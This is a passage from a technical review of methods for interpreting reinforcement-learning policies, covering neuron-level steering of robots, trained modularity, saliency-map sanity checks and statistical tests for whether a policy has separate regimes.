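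Walking robots repeat their movements, so both kinds of recording rise and fall at particular frequencies. The method divides each recording into short overlapping windows and uses a Fourier transform to measure how strong each frequency is in each one. For every movement quantity, it selects the neuron whose frequencies are closest to that quantity's. Li, Peng and colleagues call this neuron a motor primitive. Because the method compares frequencies, a neuron can match a movement even if one lags behind the other.

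The lag then helps to determine how to steer. If p is the average phase difference between the neuron and the movement, the method computes

ρ = 1 − |2p|/π.

When the two rise and fall together, p is 0 and ρ is 1, and when one rises as the other falls, p is π and ρ is −1. To increase the quantity, the researchers replace the neuron's output with cρ, where c sets the strength of the intervention. They choose c by trial and error or let a feedback controller adjust it.

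Frequency matching alone is weak evidence, because it selects a neuron for every quantity, even one that no neuron controls, and many neurons in a walking robot's policy may share the rhythm of its gait. Overwriting the selected neuron tests whether it can affect the movement. In the most direct test, Li, Peng and colleagues took a four-legged robot whose policy accepted turning commands, set the command to zero, and controlled the yaw neuron instead. The robot tracked a target direction about as precisely as it did with ordinary commands.

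The researchers also let people steer agents in situations that the agents had not trained for. A PPO driving policy trained in light traffic completed 75% of test drives in heavier traffic with obstacles. When people could activate its neurons, the completion rate rose to 95%, and the average number of collisions fell from 3.37 to 0.05. People intervened for about 2.6 steps per drive, compared with 30.6 when they controlled the steering and throttle directly. Much of the improvement came from human judgement about when to intervene, but it also required the neurons to have a reliable effect on the car.

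A neuron that can produce a movement when stimulated doesn't necessarily produce it in normal operation. For example, researchers made Cassie, a two-legged robot trained only to move forward, do a backflip by activating neurons related to its height, pitch and knee force. Training had never required a backflip, so the experiment is very unlikely to have uncovered a backflip module. Silencing the yaw neuron during an ordinary walk would better test its usual role. If the robot then had trouble turning but otherwise walked normally, the neuron would come closer to being a module.

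### Training a network to form modules

Single neurons often have no clear meaning, and large networks have too many to study individually. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, therefore looked for groups of neurons and changed the training so that such groups would form.

They used three small grid tasks. In one, the agent has to go to the correct one of two keys. In another, it has to reach a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles. The last is a three-dimensional version of the obstacle task. The agent receives the relative coordinates of the objects and moves one cell at a time. They used PPO to train its policy network, which has two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

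Each neuron has a position on an imaginary plane. Its layer determines its height, and the neurons in a layer are spread out from 0 to 1. During training, the researchers add a connection cost to the loss:

λ Σ log((d − 0.95)·|w| + 1)

The sum covers all weights w, d is the distance between the neurons that w connects, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight of 2 between neurons directly above one another (d = 1) adds log 1.1, about 0.1, to the sum. The same weight between neurons on opposite sides of the network (d ≈ 1.41) adds about 0.66, so training favours short connections.

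The logarithm also makes the penalty lower when the same total weight is spread over fewer connections. If d − 0.95 were 1, for example, one weight of 2 would add log 3, about 1.1, to the penalty, while two weights of 1 would add 2 log 2, about 1.4. The usual penalty on absolute weights would be the same in both cases.

A useful connection might still be long because of where its neurons happened to start. Soligo and colleagues therefore relocate neurons during training. They take the ten neurons with the largest total weights in each layer and swap each one into the position that most reduces the penalty on long connections. Moving a neuron leaves the network's output unchanged, because its connections move with it, but it shortens important connections. Inputs about left and right end up near the actions for moving left and right.

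Pruning then removes every weight smaller than 1% of the largest in its layer, as well as hidden neurons with very little total weight. Finally, the researchers train the remaining connections without the penalty, which recovers some of the lost performance.

### Finding the groups automatically

In the most heavily penalised networks, a person can see the groups in a diagram, but larger networks need an automatic method. Soligo and colleagues start from the Louvain algorithm, a general method for finding communities in networks by looking for connections stronger than expected by chance. If two neurons have total connection weights of 4 and 5, and the totals for all neurons add up to 100, the connection expected between them by chance is 4 × 5/100 = 0.2. A connection of weight 2 would therefore be a good reason to put them in the same community.

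This works poorly for layered networks. Neurons connect only to adjacent layers, so a module that runs from input to output has fewer internal connections than the algorithm assumes, and the algorithm splits it into pieces. Inputs that feed many neurons also cause problems, so the extended version leaves out the inputs at first and later attaches each one to the community it connects to most strongly. It then merges neighbouring communities as long as this raises the sum of two scores.

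One score is isolation, the share of a module's connection weight that stays inside it. A module with a weight of 9 inside it and 1 crossing its border has an isolation of 0.9. The other score measures how well the communities match groups of neurons whose activations rise and fall together. It is close to 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. At a moderate penalty, the extension raised average isolation from 0.70 to 0.92 and the match score from 0.28 to 0.57.

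The modules correspond to directions of movement. The three-dimensional network has one for up and down, one for left and right, and one for forward and back. The network for the key task has two modules, and both use the input that identifies the correct key.

All of these modules can contribute in any state, and the agent chooses whichever action scores highest, so the modules are not regimes. They resemble the division of the steering policy by feature, which needs no router. A researcher who looks for specialists for different situations may therefore find that the network is divided in some other way.

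### Switching off one direction

Soligo and colleagues tested what the modules do by changing their weights. To disable a module, they set all its weights to −50, and they then ran the agent for 10,000 episodes. In the three-dimensional task, the agent chose its actions as follows:

| Network | Up/down | Left/right | Forward/back | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 21.3% | 42.6% | 36.1% | 0.77 |
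| Forward/back module disabled | 40.7% | 52.9% | 6.3% | 0.40 |
| Left/right module disabled | 22.6% | 6.2% | 71.2% | 0.45 |
| Up/down module disabled | 6.0% | 22.9% | 71.1% | 0.53 |

Each change greatly reduced movement in the expected direction. This is not very surprising, because each module includes the outputs for its own two actions, and changing an output so drastically could suppress the action whatever the module normally computes. Whether the other modules kept working matters more.

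Soligo and colleagues conclude that agents with a disabled module still avoided obstacles, because the share of actions that led to failure did not rise. But these agents also took many more actions. The published frequencies imply that disabling the forward/back module increased the length of an episode from about 2.6 actions to about 25, and the share of episodes ending in failure from 23% to 60%. Some of these failures probably occurred because the agent could hardly move in one of the directions it needed and ran out of time. The agent may still have avoided obstacles well, but a lower failure rate per action does not establish that.

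Reversing the sign of every weight in a module is more informative. In the key task, doing this to the up/down module made the agent move up or down 98.6% of the time and reduced its return from 0.94 to 0.14. Up and down moves had led to success 37 times as often as to failure, but after the change they led to failure about 100 times as often as to success. This suggests that the module determines whether the agent moves up or down, as well as how often it moves along that axis.

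The modules were less independent in a network with a weaker penalty. Disabling its up/down module reduced up/down moves from 50.1% to 4.8%, but disabling its left/right module reduced left/right moves only from 49.9% to 28.0%. Soligo and colleagues expect less independence in more complex networks too, and suggest changing activations rather than weights in those networks.

### The price of modularity, and a flaw in Pong

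At the point where modules emerged, returns were 11.4% lower than normal on the obstacle task and 12.5% lower on its three-dimensional version, but only 0.8% lower on the key task. Training took 17% longer on average. However, the networks had at least about 90% fewer parameters, so they are easier to interpret and take less compute to run.

As the penalty grew stronger, the networks for the obstacle tasks also relied more on the goal and less on the obstacles, until they used only information about the goal. Some of the tidiness therefore came from computing less rather than from organizing the same computation better.

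On Pong, the researchers found a single module, which fits the pattern in the grid tasks because the paddle moves along only one axis. The result is also reassuring because it shows that the method does not always produce several parts. However, the researchers seem to have reached it by looking at the network, since the detection score gives an undivided network an isolation of zero.

The pruned Pong network could win every game with just 37 parameters, and it was small enough to reveal a flaw. It relied heavily on the position of the opponent's paddle. That paddle followed the ball, so its position was a good proxy for the ball's, but the agent would do badly against an opponent with a different strategy. Delfosse and colleagues had already found this problem in another kind of Pong agent in 2024, so finding it again confirmed that the method could expose a real weakness.

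Soligo and colleagues fixed the flaw by removing the opponent's position from the inputs and retraining the agent, which could still win every game. The repair depended more on sparsity than on modularity. The network had only one module, so the researchers learned about the flaw from the few connections that remained.

### Do ordinary networks have modules?

Soligo and colleagues' modules exist at least partly because training encouraged them, so they are weak evidence of how an ordinary policy works. Networks trained without the penalty had modules that were much less isolated than those in any penalised network. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) also links modules to sparsity, in networks that learn several tasks at once.

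This objection matters more to an auditor who receives a finished network than to an engineer who is about to train a robot. The engineer can add the penalty and accept a somewhat lower return for a policy that is easier to inspect. If the auditor retrained the network with the penalty, the result would be a different policy, possibly one that ignores obstacles, and studying it would raise the same problem as studying a distilled copy.

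Some evidence suggests that ordinary policies have parts that can be located. The robots in the experiments by Li, Peng and colleagues were not specially trained to be modular, yet some of their neurons could control particular movements. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a larger agent, a transformer with five million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The researchers first used probes, simple models that read information from activations, to find and replace the agent's intermediate goals, but had little success. They report better results from sparse fine-tuning, which changes only a few weights. It identified small sets of weights that determine which rewards the agent pursues.

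Retraining a small set of weights can be sufficient to give the agent a new goal, which makes those weights attractive candidates for a module. However, other changes might have the same effect, and the selected weights may not have represented the old goal. To call them a module, a researcher would also need to show that they had an identifiable function before the retraining.

### A maze agent that reuses its channels

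An agent trained on Heist, a Procgen game, gives a more direct reason to doubt that ordinary networks divide neatly into modules. Heist is a maze in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. A network with separate modules for separate goals might have one group of neurons for each key. In 2023, Mini and colleagues found something similar in a simpler maze agent. Certain channels, which are grids of activations covering the whole image, responded to a piece of cheese, and changing them could redirect the agent.

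The Heist agent used the same channels for all its targets. Researchers placed each of the four items in turn at the end of a T-shaped maze and recorded the average activation of each channel along the same path. Across items, the recordings differed in overall level but rose and fell almost identically, with average correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 in two of the layers.

This let the researchers change the agent's target without selecting any neurons. In a maze with no locks and one item in each of its four arms, the agent collected the blue key first 93% of the time. When they added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, the agent went for the green key 94% of the time and still found its way around the maze.

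Strongly negative activations seem to mark areas the agent still has to visit. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 to −0.8 as the agent collected the items. When the researchers set the activations for three arms of the maze to zero, the agent went into the remaining arm every time. This is better evidence than the added constant, because zero is within the normal range of these activations, while the constant may push the network into states that never occur in play.

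The neurons might still have combined several specialised signals that a better method could separate. To check, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that represent activations with a larger set of units, only some of which are active at a time. The new units followed the same pattern, and changing one of them could send the agent to several different targets.

The agent therefore has a mechanism that researchers can identify and alter, but it does not have a separate module for each goal. The same channels contribute to every target, but how strongly they activate, and where on the map, depends on the target. These results come from one small network, mostly at one point in its training, so it is unknown whether other agents work this way. If they do, a method that assigns each neuron to exactly one module will miss how they choose their goals.

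### Modules that do not carry the policy

Visible modules can also be misleading. Ramavarapu, Udupi and Gautam (2026), in *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning*, built policies mainly from spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses like those in the brain. They divided each network into communities before training. A controller receives the state, each action has its own community, and two other communities, called latent modules, are meant to hold internal state. In a diagram of the network, information appears to travel from the controller to the actions both directly and through the latent modules.

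The researchers tested this in 240 networks trained on CartPole, following a preregistered plan. They first cut the direct connections from the controller to the actions, leaving only the path through the latent modules. Returns fell to between 10 and 32, about what random actions earn (22.8). The drop was inevitable in a third of the networks, because their latent modules had no connections to the actions. In the others, the path existed but could not sustain the policy's performance by itself.

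Removing the latent modules completely also reduced returns, by 31 to 287 points depending on the type of network. But when Ramavarapu and colleagues cut only the modules' outgoing connections, most networks played about as well as before, and some improved by around 40 points. Relying on complete removal alone could therefore lead a researcher to overestimate how much the modules contributed to the computation.

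The two results are consistent because each neuron in these networks has a fixed total output. The latent modules absorb part of the controller's signal, and without them all of it reaches the actions. The trained policy depends on how much of the signal they absorb, even though it makes little use of their output.

In one type of network, testing the two latent modules only one at a time would have made both look essential. Cutting the output of one reduced the typical return by 77 points, and cutting the output of the other reduced it by 117. Cutting both reduced it by only 3, probably because the two small outputs normally balance each other.

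The same modules in these networks could look essential or irrelevant depending on which connections the researchers cut. This is a useful warning for anyone who tests modules by removing them, although these networks are unusual and nobody trained their latent modules to do a particular job.

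## Whether attribution maps show what a policy uses

Removing an input can be as misleading as removing a module. Many attribution methods score a feature by removing it and measuring how the output changes, but there are several ways to remove a pixel or a velocity, and they can give different scores. A clustering algorithm works only from these scores, so if they reflect the removal method more than the policy, the regimes it finds will too.

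### One policy, four sets of scores

In the steering policy, a = g − 4·max(0, c − 0.5), the hazard starts to matter at c = 0.5. Four ways of scoring the hazard's closeness give these results:

| Method | c = 0.2 | c = 0.6 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline c = 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline c = 1 | +2 | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| Shapley value | +0.5 | +0.1 | −1.1 |

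The Shapley calculation assumes that c is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and is independent of g. The hazard term then averages −0.5, and the score is the term's difference from that average.

Only the gradient takes two separate values. With a baseline of c = 0, the score stays at zero up to c = 0.5 and then grows gradually, so there is no gap at which to split the scores into clusters. Running k-means with k = 2 on these hazard scores alone puts the boundary at about c = 0.68. This groups states at c = 0.6, where the vehicle is already swerving, with states where the hazard is far away.

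A baseline of c = 1 reverses how a person would interpret the groups. Removing the feature now means imagining the hazard right beside the vehicle, where the policy would swerve by 2. A distant hazard scores +2 and a close one only +0.4, so the hazard seems to matter most when it is far away. The k-means boundary stays at 0.68 because the new baseline adds 2 to every score. This shift is uniform only because the goal and the hazard contribute separately to the output. If the output were g × c, changing the hazard's baseline from 0 to 1 would change its score by −g/2, which varies between states, so the groups could change as well.

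These scores are all correct, but they measure different things. The gradient measures the effect of moving the hazard slightly, while integrated gradients measures the effect of moving it all the way from the baseline. A researcher looking for states in which the policy follows one rule needs the gradient, while someone explaining a particular swerve needs integrated gradients, which gives the size of the hazard's contribution. ASAP's start-state baseline is easier to defend than an arbitrary zero because the agent visits that state, but the scores still depend on the choice of baseline.

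### Planted pixels and chess puzzles

In an ordinary trained network, nobody knows the right scores in advance. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, got around this by planting a feature that they knew the agent would use. To make a map, they blurred a small patch of the frame and recorded how the logits changed. Logits are the numbers that the network converts into action probabilities. The score for the patch is half the sum of the squared changes:

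S = ½‖z(I) − z(I′)‖²

z stands for the logits, I for the original frame and I′ for the frame with the blurred patch. If blurring a patch raises one logit by 1, lowers another by 1 and leaves the rest alone, the patch scores 1. The researchers preferred a blur to a grey square because a square adds edges that were not in the game, whereas a blur mainly makes an object's position uncertain.

For the test, the researchers added "hint pixels" at the top of the frame that encoded the action a strong expert would take. One group of agents learned to predict the expert's actions with these hints available, while a control group learned the same task with random values in the hint pixels. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but their attribution maps differed clearly in all three games. The researchers also showed 31 students videos of a hint-reading agent and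 a control agent playing Breakout. The share who judged the control agent's strategy more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1% when the videos included the maps.

This is good evidence because the researchers knew what the maps should show. It is also an easy case, because the hints never moved and contained everything the agent needed. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in this case. Grouping states requires finer distinctions, such as whether the agent relies on the ball and the paddle or on the ball and the bricks.

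The same study found something that looks like a regime. In Breakout, the left side of the wall became salient within a single frame and stayed salient until the agent had finished its tunnel. Such an abrupt switch would suit a clustering method well, but it appeared in the maps for the network's value estimate, which the researchers made separately from the maps for its policy. Clustering value maps groups states by what affects the expected return, which may not be what determines the action.

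Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, tried to restrict the score to the action being explained. In one of their chess positions, the white queen plays no part in the winning move, but removing it makes every move worse, so earlier methods mark it as important. Their method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), works in three steps:

1. Convert the Q-values into probabilities and compute Δp, the drop in the chosen action's probability when the feature is removed.
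2. Compute D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities of the other actions after and before the removal, and set K = 1/(1 + D).
3. Combine the two into the score 2KΔp/(K + Δp).

Suppose three actions have Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, and removing a feature lowers all of them by 1. The probabilities stay the same, so the score is zero. If the removal instead raises the second value from 1 to 3, the chosen action's probability falls from 0.67 to 0.26, although its own value has not changed. K is meant to lower the score of such a feature, but here K is 0.85 and lowers the score only from 0.58 to 0.55. The reduction can be much larger in chess, where dozens of other moves may be available.

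Forty chess players solved 56.7% of the puzzles they saw without a map, 72.4% of those with a SARFA map, and only 40.8% of those with a map from the blurring method's formula. In 100 puzzles, SARFA maps also better matched three expert players' judgments of which pieces mattered. These results show that SARFA maps help people understand a position. The results are weaker evidence about what the program used, because a program can find the right move for reasons no expert would give. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2021 result with the same limitation, in which the saliency maps of PPO agents became more similar to human gaze as the agents improved.

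### Claims that failed when the game changed

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims that researchers had made about agents based on saliency maps. Forty offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test as stated, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. To be testable, this claim needs a prediction, for example that replacing the diver with an enemy would leave the agent's action unchanged.

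Atrey and colleagues then turned three claims of their own into predictions. They used Toybox, a version of Atari games whose state researchers can edit, so they could move objects instead of painting over pixels. They trained agents with A2C and made three kinds of maps for each test, based on gradients, on blurring and on masking whole objects.

One claim was that a Breakout agent aims at tunnels. If so, a tunnel should remain salient wherever it is. Shifting the bricks sideways made the tunnel less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern.

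Another claim was that an agent playing Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, used the displayed score to keep track of its route, because the score was often as salient as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it repeatedly or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's total reward changed in every case, usually because the agent died early, so the display did affect its play. But the score's saliency hardly changed, and the correlation between changes in saliency and changes in reward was only 0.04 to 0.27.

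The third claim, based on watching the maps, was that Amidar enemies become more salient as they approach the player. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and saliency was never larger than about 0.3 in either direction. Moving the enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect on their saliency.

These failures do not all count against the maps. In the claim about enemies, people mistakenly thought they saw a pattern that the maps did not contain. In Breakout, people may have misinterpreted a correct map. The test assumes that the network treats all tunnels alike, but the network may have learned to respond to a tunnel only in certain places. A correct map should then change when the tunnel moves. The Amidar score is more worrying for clustering, because the maps stayed similar while the agent's performance changed. Even this evidence is limited, since reward depends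 on hundreds of decisions and each map describes only one.

The results therefore best support caution in labeling clusters of maps. A cluster of maps that highlight a tunnel could be a real regime, but the label "aiming at tunnels" would be wrong if the agent responds to one corner of the screen.

### Maps that survive random weights

A more basic problem is that a map may hardly depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on image classifiers by replacing the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. The maps changed for plain gradients and for Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same maps as before. These looked much like the output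 of an edge detector, which involves no training.

With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird was still visible after many more layers had been. The outline remains because the method multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, and that difference contains the picture. Clustering the absolute scores could therefore produce neat groups even from a random network, because the game's screens themselves fall into groups.

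Failing this test is not conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that guided backpropagation passed on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. A map that passes may still highlight the wrong pixels, since passing only shows that the map depends on the weights.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied the randomisation test to DQNs trained on four games. The blurring method's maps changed little when the output layer was randomised, although this layer has the most direct effect on the action. Replacing the blur with black patches did not help. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of all the logits, made the maps depend much more on the weights, which supports Puri and colleagues' criticism. This finding is compatible with the hint-pixel result, because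 a hint that strongly affects every output will stand out even in a map that combines all the actions.

Huber and colleagues also ran an insertion test. They started with a frame completely masked in either black or random noise and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, most salient first. If the map is right, the advantage of the agent's original action should recover quickly. The table shows the average area under the recovery curve, so higher is better.

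| Map | Pac-Man, black | Pac-Man, noise | Frostbite, black | Frostbite, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARFA | 1.70 | −0.74 | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| Black patches | 1.23 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Blurring | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Random map | 0.06 | −0.22 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

With black masks, SARFA does far better than a random map. With noise masks, it does worse than a random map in both games, although the scores vary widely between states. When the researchers produced the SARFA maps by blurring parts of the frame instead, SARFA did well with noise masks and about as badly as a random map with black ones. Each map therefore seems to describe how the agent reacts to particular kinds of damage to the image, and clusters of these maps would have the same limitation.

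Which output a map explains also matters. The other methods regularly highlighted the in-game score, which indicates how well the game is going, but none of the SARFA maps the researchers looked at did. A map like SARFA's is the better starting point for regimes defined by how the policy chooses its actions.

### Learned masks in six environments

Newer methods train a network to produce the maps, as ASAP does for states with a few features. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, do this for images. Their network, VisionMask, outputs a map for every available action and uses each one to blend the frame with a reference image. The agent stays fixed and responds to the blended frames. Training pushes the maps towards four goals:

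- The map for the chosen action should lead the agent to choose that action.
- The maps for other actions should not lead to it.
- The pixels that a map leaves out should give the agent no reason to prefer any action.
- Each map should cover only a small part of the frame.

Zuo and colleagues measured faithfulness in three ways. Accuracy is the share of states in which the agent chooses the same action on the masked frame. Deletion removes the most important pixels first and averages the chosen action's probability along the way, so lower is better. Insertion adds them first, so higher is better. The researchers used four video games (Super Mario Bros, Enduro, Seaquest and MsPacman), the three-dimensional game VizDoom and a highway driving simulator. The five methods for comparison included SARFA and the blurring method. The others came from image classification: LIME fits a simple model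 to the effects of removing patches, RISE averages over random masks, and Explainer trains a network to draw masks. These are the results for two games, in per cent:

| Method | Mario accuracy | Mario deletion | Mario insertion | Seaquest accuracy | Seaquest deletion | Seaquest insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionMask | 95.9 | 20.4 | 67.6 | 99.6 | 6.4 | 34.3 |
| Explainer | 92.2 | 23.6 | 49.0 | 95.3 | 13.4 | 30.0 |
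| RISE | 80.5 | 18.9 | 38.0 | 92.0 | 8.1 | 29.0 |
| LIME | 78.7 | 27.0 | 30.2 | 90.1 | 14.3 | 21.4 |
| SARFA | 16.9 | 55.6 | 21.4 | 44.8 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Blurring | 16.9 | 56.4 | 20.2 | 44.6 | 14.4 | 7.9 |

VisionMask was best on all three measures in all six environments, except that RISE did slightly better on deletion in Mario. But the gap in accuracy exaggerates VisionMask's advantage. VisionMask is trained directly for accuracy, while SARFA and the blurring method score one patch at a time and were not designed to produce usable masks. A map that keeps the whole frame would get 100% accuracy, and RISE, whose maps mark almost everything, reached 80 to 93%. Deletion depends only on how a map ranks the pixels, and there SARFA came close to VisionMask in Seaquest.

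The scores also depend on the reference image. In Mario, using black instead of the game's background lowered VisionMask's insertion score from 67.5 to 51.7, which is worse, and its deletion score from 20.4 to 16.8, which is better. Zuo and colleagues chose the background because it gave the best balance.

The edited frames in the VisionMask paper are more persuasive than its survey, in which most of the 63 participants said the maps helped them understand the agent. When the researchers removed a piranha plant that VisionMask had highlighted, Mario jumped right instead of moving left. Removing the car ahead in Enduro made the agent accelerate, and removing a shark in Seaquest made it stop firing. These are selected examples, but they test the maps by changing objects the agent might respond to.

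Nobody appears to have clustered VisionMask's maps. Its training pushes the maps for different actions apart, so clustering the maps for the policy's chosen actions might do little more than group the states by action.

### Checks to run before clustering

No single score can prove that a set of attribution maps is correct. *XAI-Units* (2025) explains that evaluation metrics usually only compare methods with each other, because the true attributions are unknown. Maier and colleagues are trying to change this by rebuilding the Atari 2600 console as a program that gradients can pass through. It reproduces 64 games exactly, and every step of its computation is known. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but the ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick was zero because the cannon's position is a whole number that does not respond to tiny changes. A smoothed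 version placed the whole effect on the cannon. The example shows that an attribution of zero can be badly wrong, although the researchers have not yet studied a trained agent this way.

Until such tests exist for policies, a researcher can run three checks before trusting any clusters. The easiest is to compute maps of the same states for the trained network and for a copy with randomised weights, then cluster both sets. If the groups are similar, they probably describe the states and not what the network has learned.

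A researcher can also repeat the clustering with several attribution methods and baselines to check which states stay together. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a finding that methods widely treated as interchangeable often rank features quite differently, with median correlations below 0.5. It argues that such disagreement is informative only if the methods explain the same output and use the same baseline and kind of masking, so a researcher should change one of these at a time. In the steering example, the boundary moves from 0.5 to 0.68 because gradients and integrated gradients measure different things, not because either calculation is unstable.

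The masking should also keep states realistic. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, describes how replacing pixels with a fixed value can distort the results, and points to replacements that resemble real data. In a game, the researcher can edit the game state, as Atrey and colleagues did. In Mountain Car, this could mean replacing the velocity with one that the car has reached at the same position. The network then responds to a situation it could meet in practice, so its reaction is better evidence of how it normally decides.

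Even after these checks, high scores deserve more trust than low ones. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared estimated Shapley values for units of sparse autoencoders with the measured effects of deleting those units, and most of the associations were no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It also warns that a unit may be in use even if deleting it has no visible effect, since the effect may be spread thinly over many others. A similar problem can arise with a policy's inputs. If an agent can infer the ball's position from either the ball or the opponent's paddle, masking one of them may change nothing. A regime defined by a feature the policy seems not to use therefore has weaker support than one defined by a feature it clearly uses.

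## Whether a policy has separate regimes, and how many

Clustering attribution maps with k-means cannot show that a policy has separate regimes, even if the maps are perfectly accurate, because k-means returns k groups whatever the data. A procedure for counting regimes must be able to find just one, and most of the usual procedures can't. For example, Soligo and colleagues' detection score penalizes undivided networks, such as the one they found in Pong.

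### Scores and losses that rule out a single group

Researchers often choose the number of clusters by silhouette score. For a state x, the score is

s(x) = (d₂ − d₁) / max(d₁, d₂),

where d₁ is the average distance from x to the other states in its group and d₂ is the average distance to the states in the nearest other group. The researcher averages the scores over all states for each k and keeps the k with the highest average.

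Take four states of the steering policy that differ only in the hazard's closeness, with c = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The vehicle follows the rule a = g in all of them, so there is one regime. With k = 2, k-means puts the two lower values in one group and the two higher values in the other. For the state at 0.1, d₁ is 0.1 and d₂ is 0.25, which gives a score of 0.6. For the state at 0.2, d₁ is 0.1 and d₂ is 0.15, which gives 0.33. The other two states have the same scores by symmetry, so the average is 0.47. With three groups, the average is at most 0.13, so the procedure selects two regimes. It can't return one, because d₂ is undefined without a second group.

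The search that Deproost and colleagues use to place new cells starts at k = 2 for this reason. They take a positive score as a sign of good clustering, but the four steering states also have a positive score. This matters little for their purpose, because an unnecessary specialist makes a copy longer without making it act worse, but it matters a great deal for counting a policy's regimes.

Other methods fix the number in advance and then push states into every group. ASAP does this by dividing by the size of each hyperstate. *Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* does it with a separate term in the training loss. Its agent, PA-MoE, is a language model that carries out household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld. It has four experts, each a small set of extra weights added to the same frozen model, and a router that picks one expert for each step.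 The balancing term is

Σ (fₖ − 1/4)²,

where fₖ is the share of steps that go to expert k. The term is 0 if all four experts are equally busy and 0.75 if one expert does everything. When the researchers removed it, nearly all decisions went to a single expert, and the success rate fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. The term evidently helps the agent learn, but it also means that four busy experts are not evidence of four phases in the task. The paper defines a phase as an unbroken stretch of steps with the same expert, so even a router that chose at random would produce phases.

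### Tests that can return one

One remedy is to run the same clustering on data that have no clusters. Splitting values spread evenly along a line into two groups cuts the total squared distance to the centres to a quarter, because each group is half as wide, and gives an average silhouette score of about 0.63. Real clusters have to beat these figures. The gap statistic, a standard version of this comparison, includes k = 1 among the candidates and selects it when a split helps the real data no more than it helps the evenly spread data.

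The steering policy's gradients pass the test easily, because two centres reduce the distance to zero. Integrated gradients with a baseline of c = 0 also pass. If c is spread evenly from 0 to 1, splitting the hazard scores into two groups reduces their squared distance to the centres to about a sixth. The test would correctly reject a single regime, but it wouldn't show that the groups are correct, since k-means would still put the boundary at 0.68 instead of 0.5.

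Choosing comparison data is difficult for policies because agents don't visit states evenly. An agent that spends most of its time in two parts of a maze will produce two groups of states even if it follows the same rule in both. A stricter comparison keeps the visited states but replaces the policy with a single linear function fitted to its actions. If the linear function's maps cluster as clearly as the original policy's, the clusters probably come from the states.

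Researchers who already have labels can shuffle them instead. In *Terrain Traversal Without Motion Priors*, Ly, Le and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to cross varied terrain, along with a network that turns its depth images into 64 numbers. To test whether images of the same type of terrain lie close together in this representation, they calculated the silhouette score of the terrain types. It was −0.11, four to five standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random shufflings of the labels. Ly and colleagues take this as evidence that the terrains are not completely inseparable. That conclusion is reasonable, since a simple classifier identified the terrain from the 64 numbers 59.9% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But compact clusters would have scored above the shuffled labels. A representation can contain information about terrain without dividing into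 one group per terrain.

The researchers also point out a weakness in shuffling. Images from one episode resemble each other, so labels that follow episodes can look meaningful when compared with labels shuffled image by image. Shuffling the labels of whole episodes would avoid this. Shuffling is no use for testing groups that k-means has just found, because k-means fits its labels to the data and almost any shuffled version will fit worse.

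Agreement between random seeds is another check. K-means starts from random centres, so different runs may group the data differently if there are no clear groups. Suppose four states lie at the corners of a square. One run may pair the top two and the bottom two, while another pairs the left two and the right two. For only two of the six pairs of states do the runs agree on whether the pair belongs together. Such disagreement counts strongly against the groups, but stable groups aren't necessarily real, since k-means splits evenly spread values on a line in the middle nearly every time, even though they form no separate groups.

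Retraining the policy, unlike repeating the clustering, tests whether the regimes are features of the task. If they change when a new network learns the same task, they are not, though they may still be real features of each network, as the taxi-driving clones of Gross and colleagues suggest. An auditor with one finished network needs agreement between clustering runs, while a researcher making claims about how agents solve Mountain Car also needs agreement between training runs.

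The most direct test is to fit one specialist, then two, then three, and measure how well each version predicts the policy's actions in episodes left out of the fitting. Whole episodes are left out, rather than individual steps, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. For the steering policy, one linear specialist has some prediction error and two have none, so the policy has two regimes.

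This clear answer depends on the policy having a corner at c = 0.5. If the hazard term were −4c² instead, the action would curve smoothly, and each doubling of the number of equally wide linear pieces would divide the squared error by 16, with no natural place to stop. The number of pieces that worked best on held-out data would then depend on how many recordings were available, and a specialist that could include c² would need only one regime. The number of regimes may therefore be undefined until someone specifies what kind of rule counts as a single regime.

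### Replacing the router's choice with a random one

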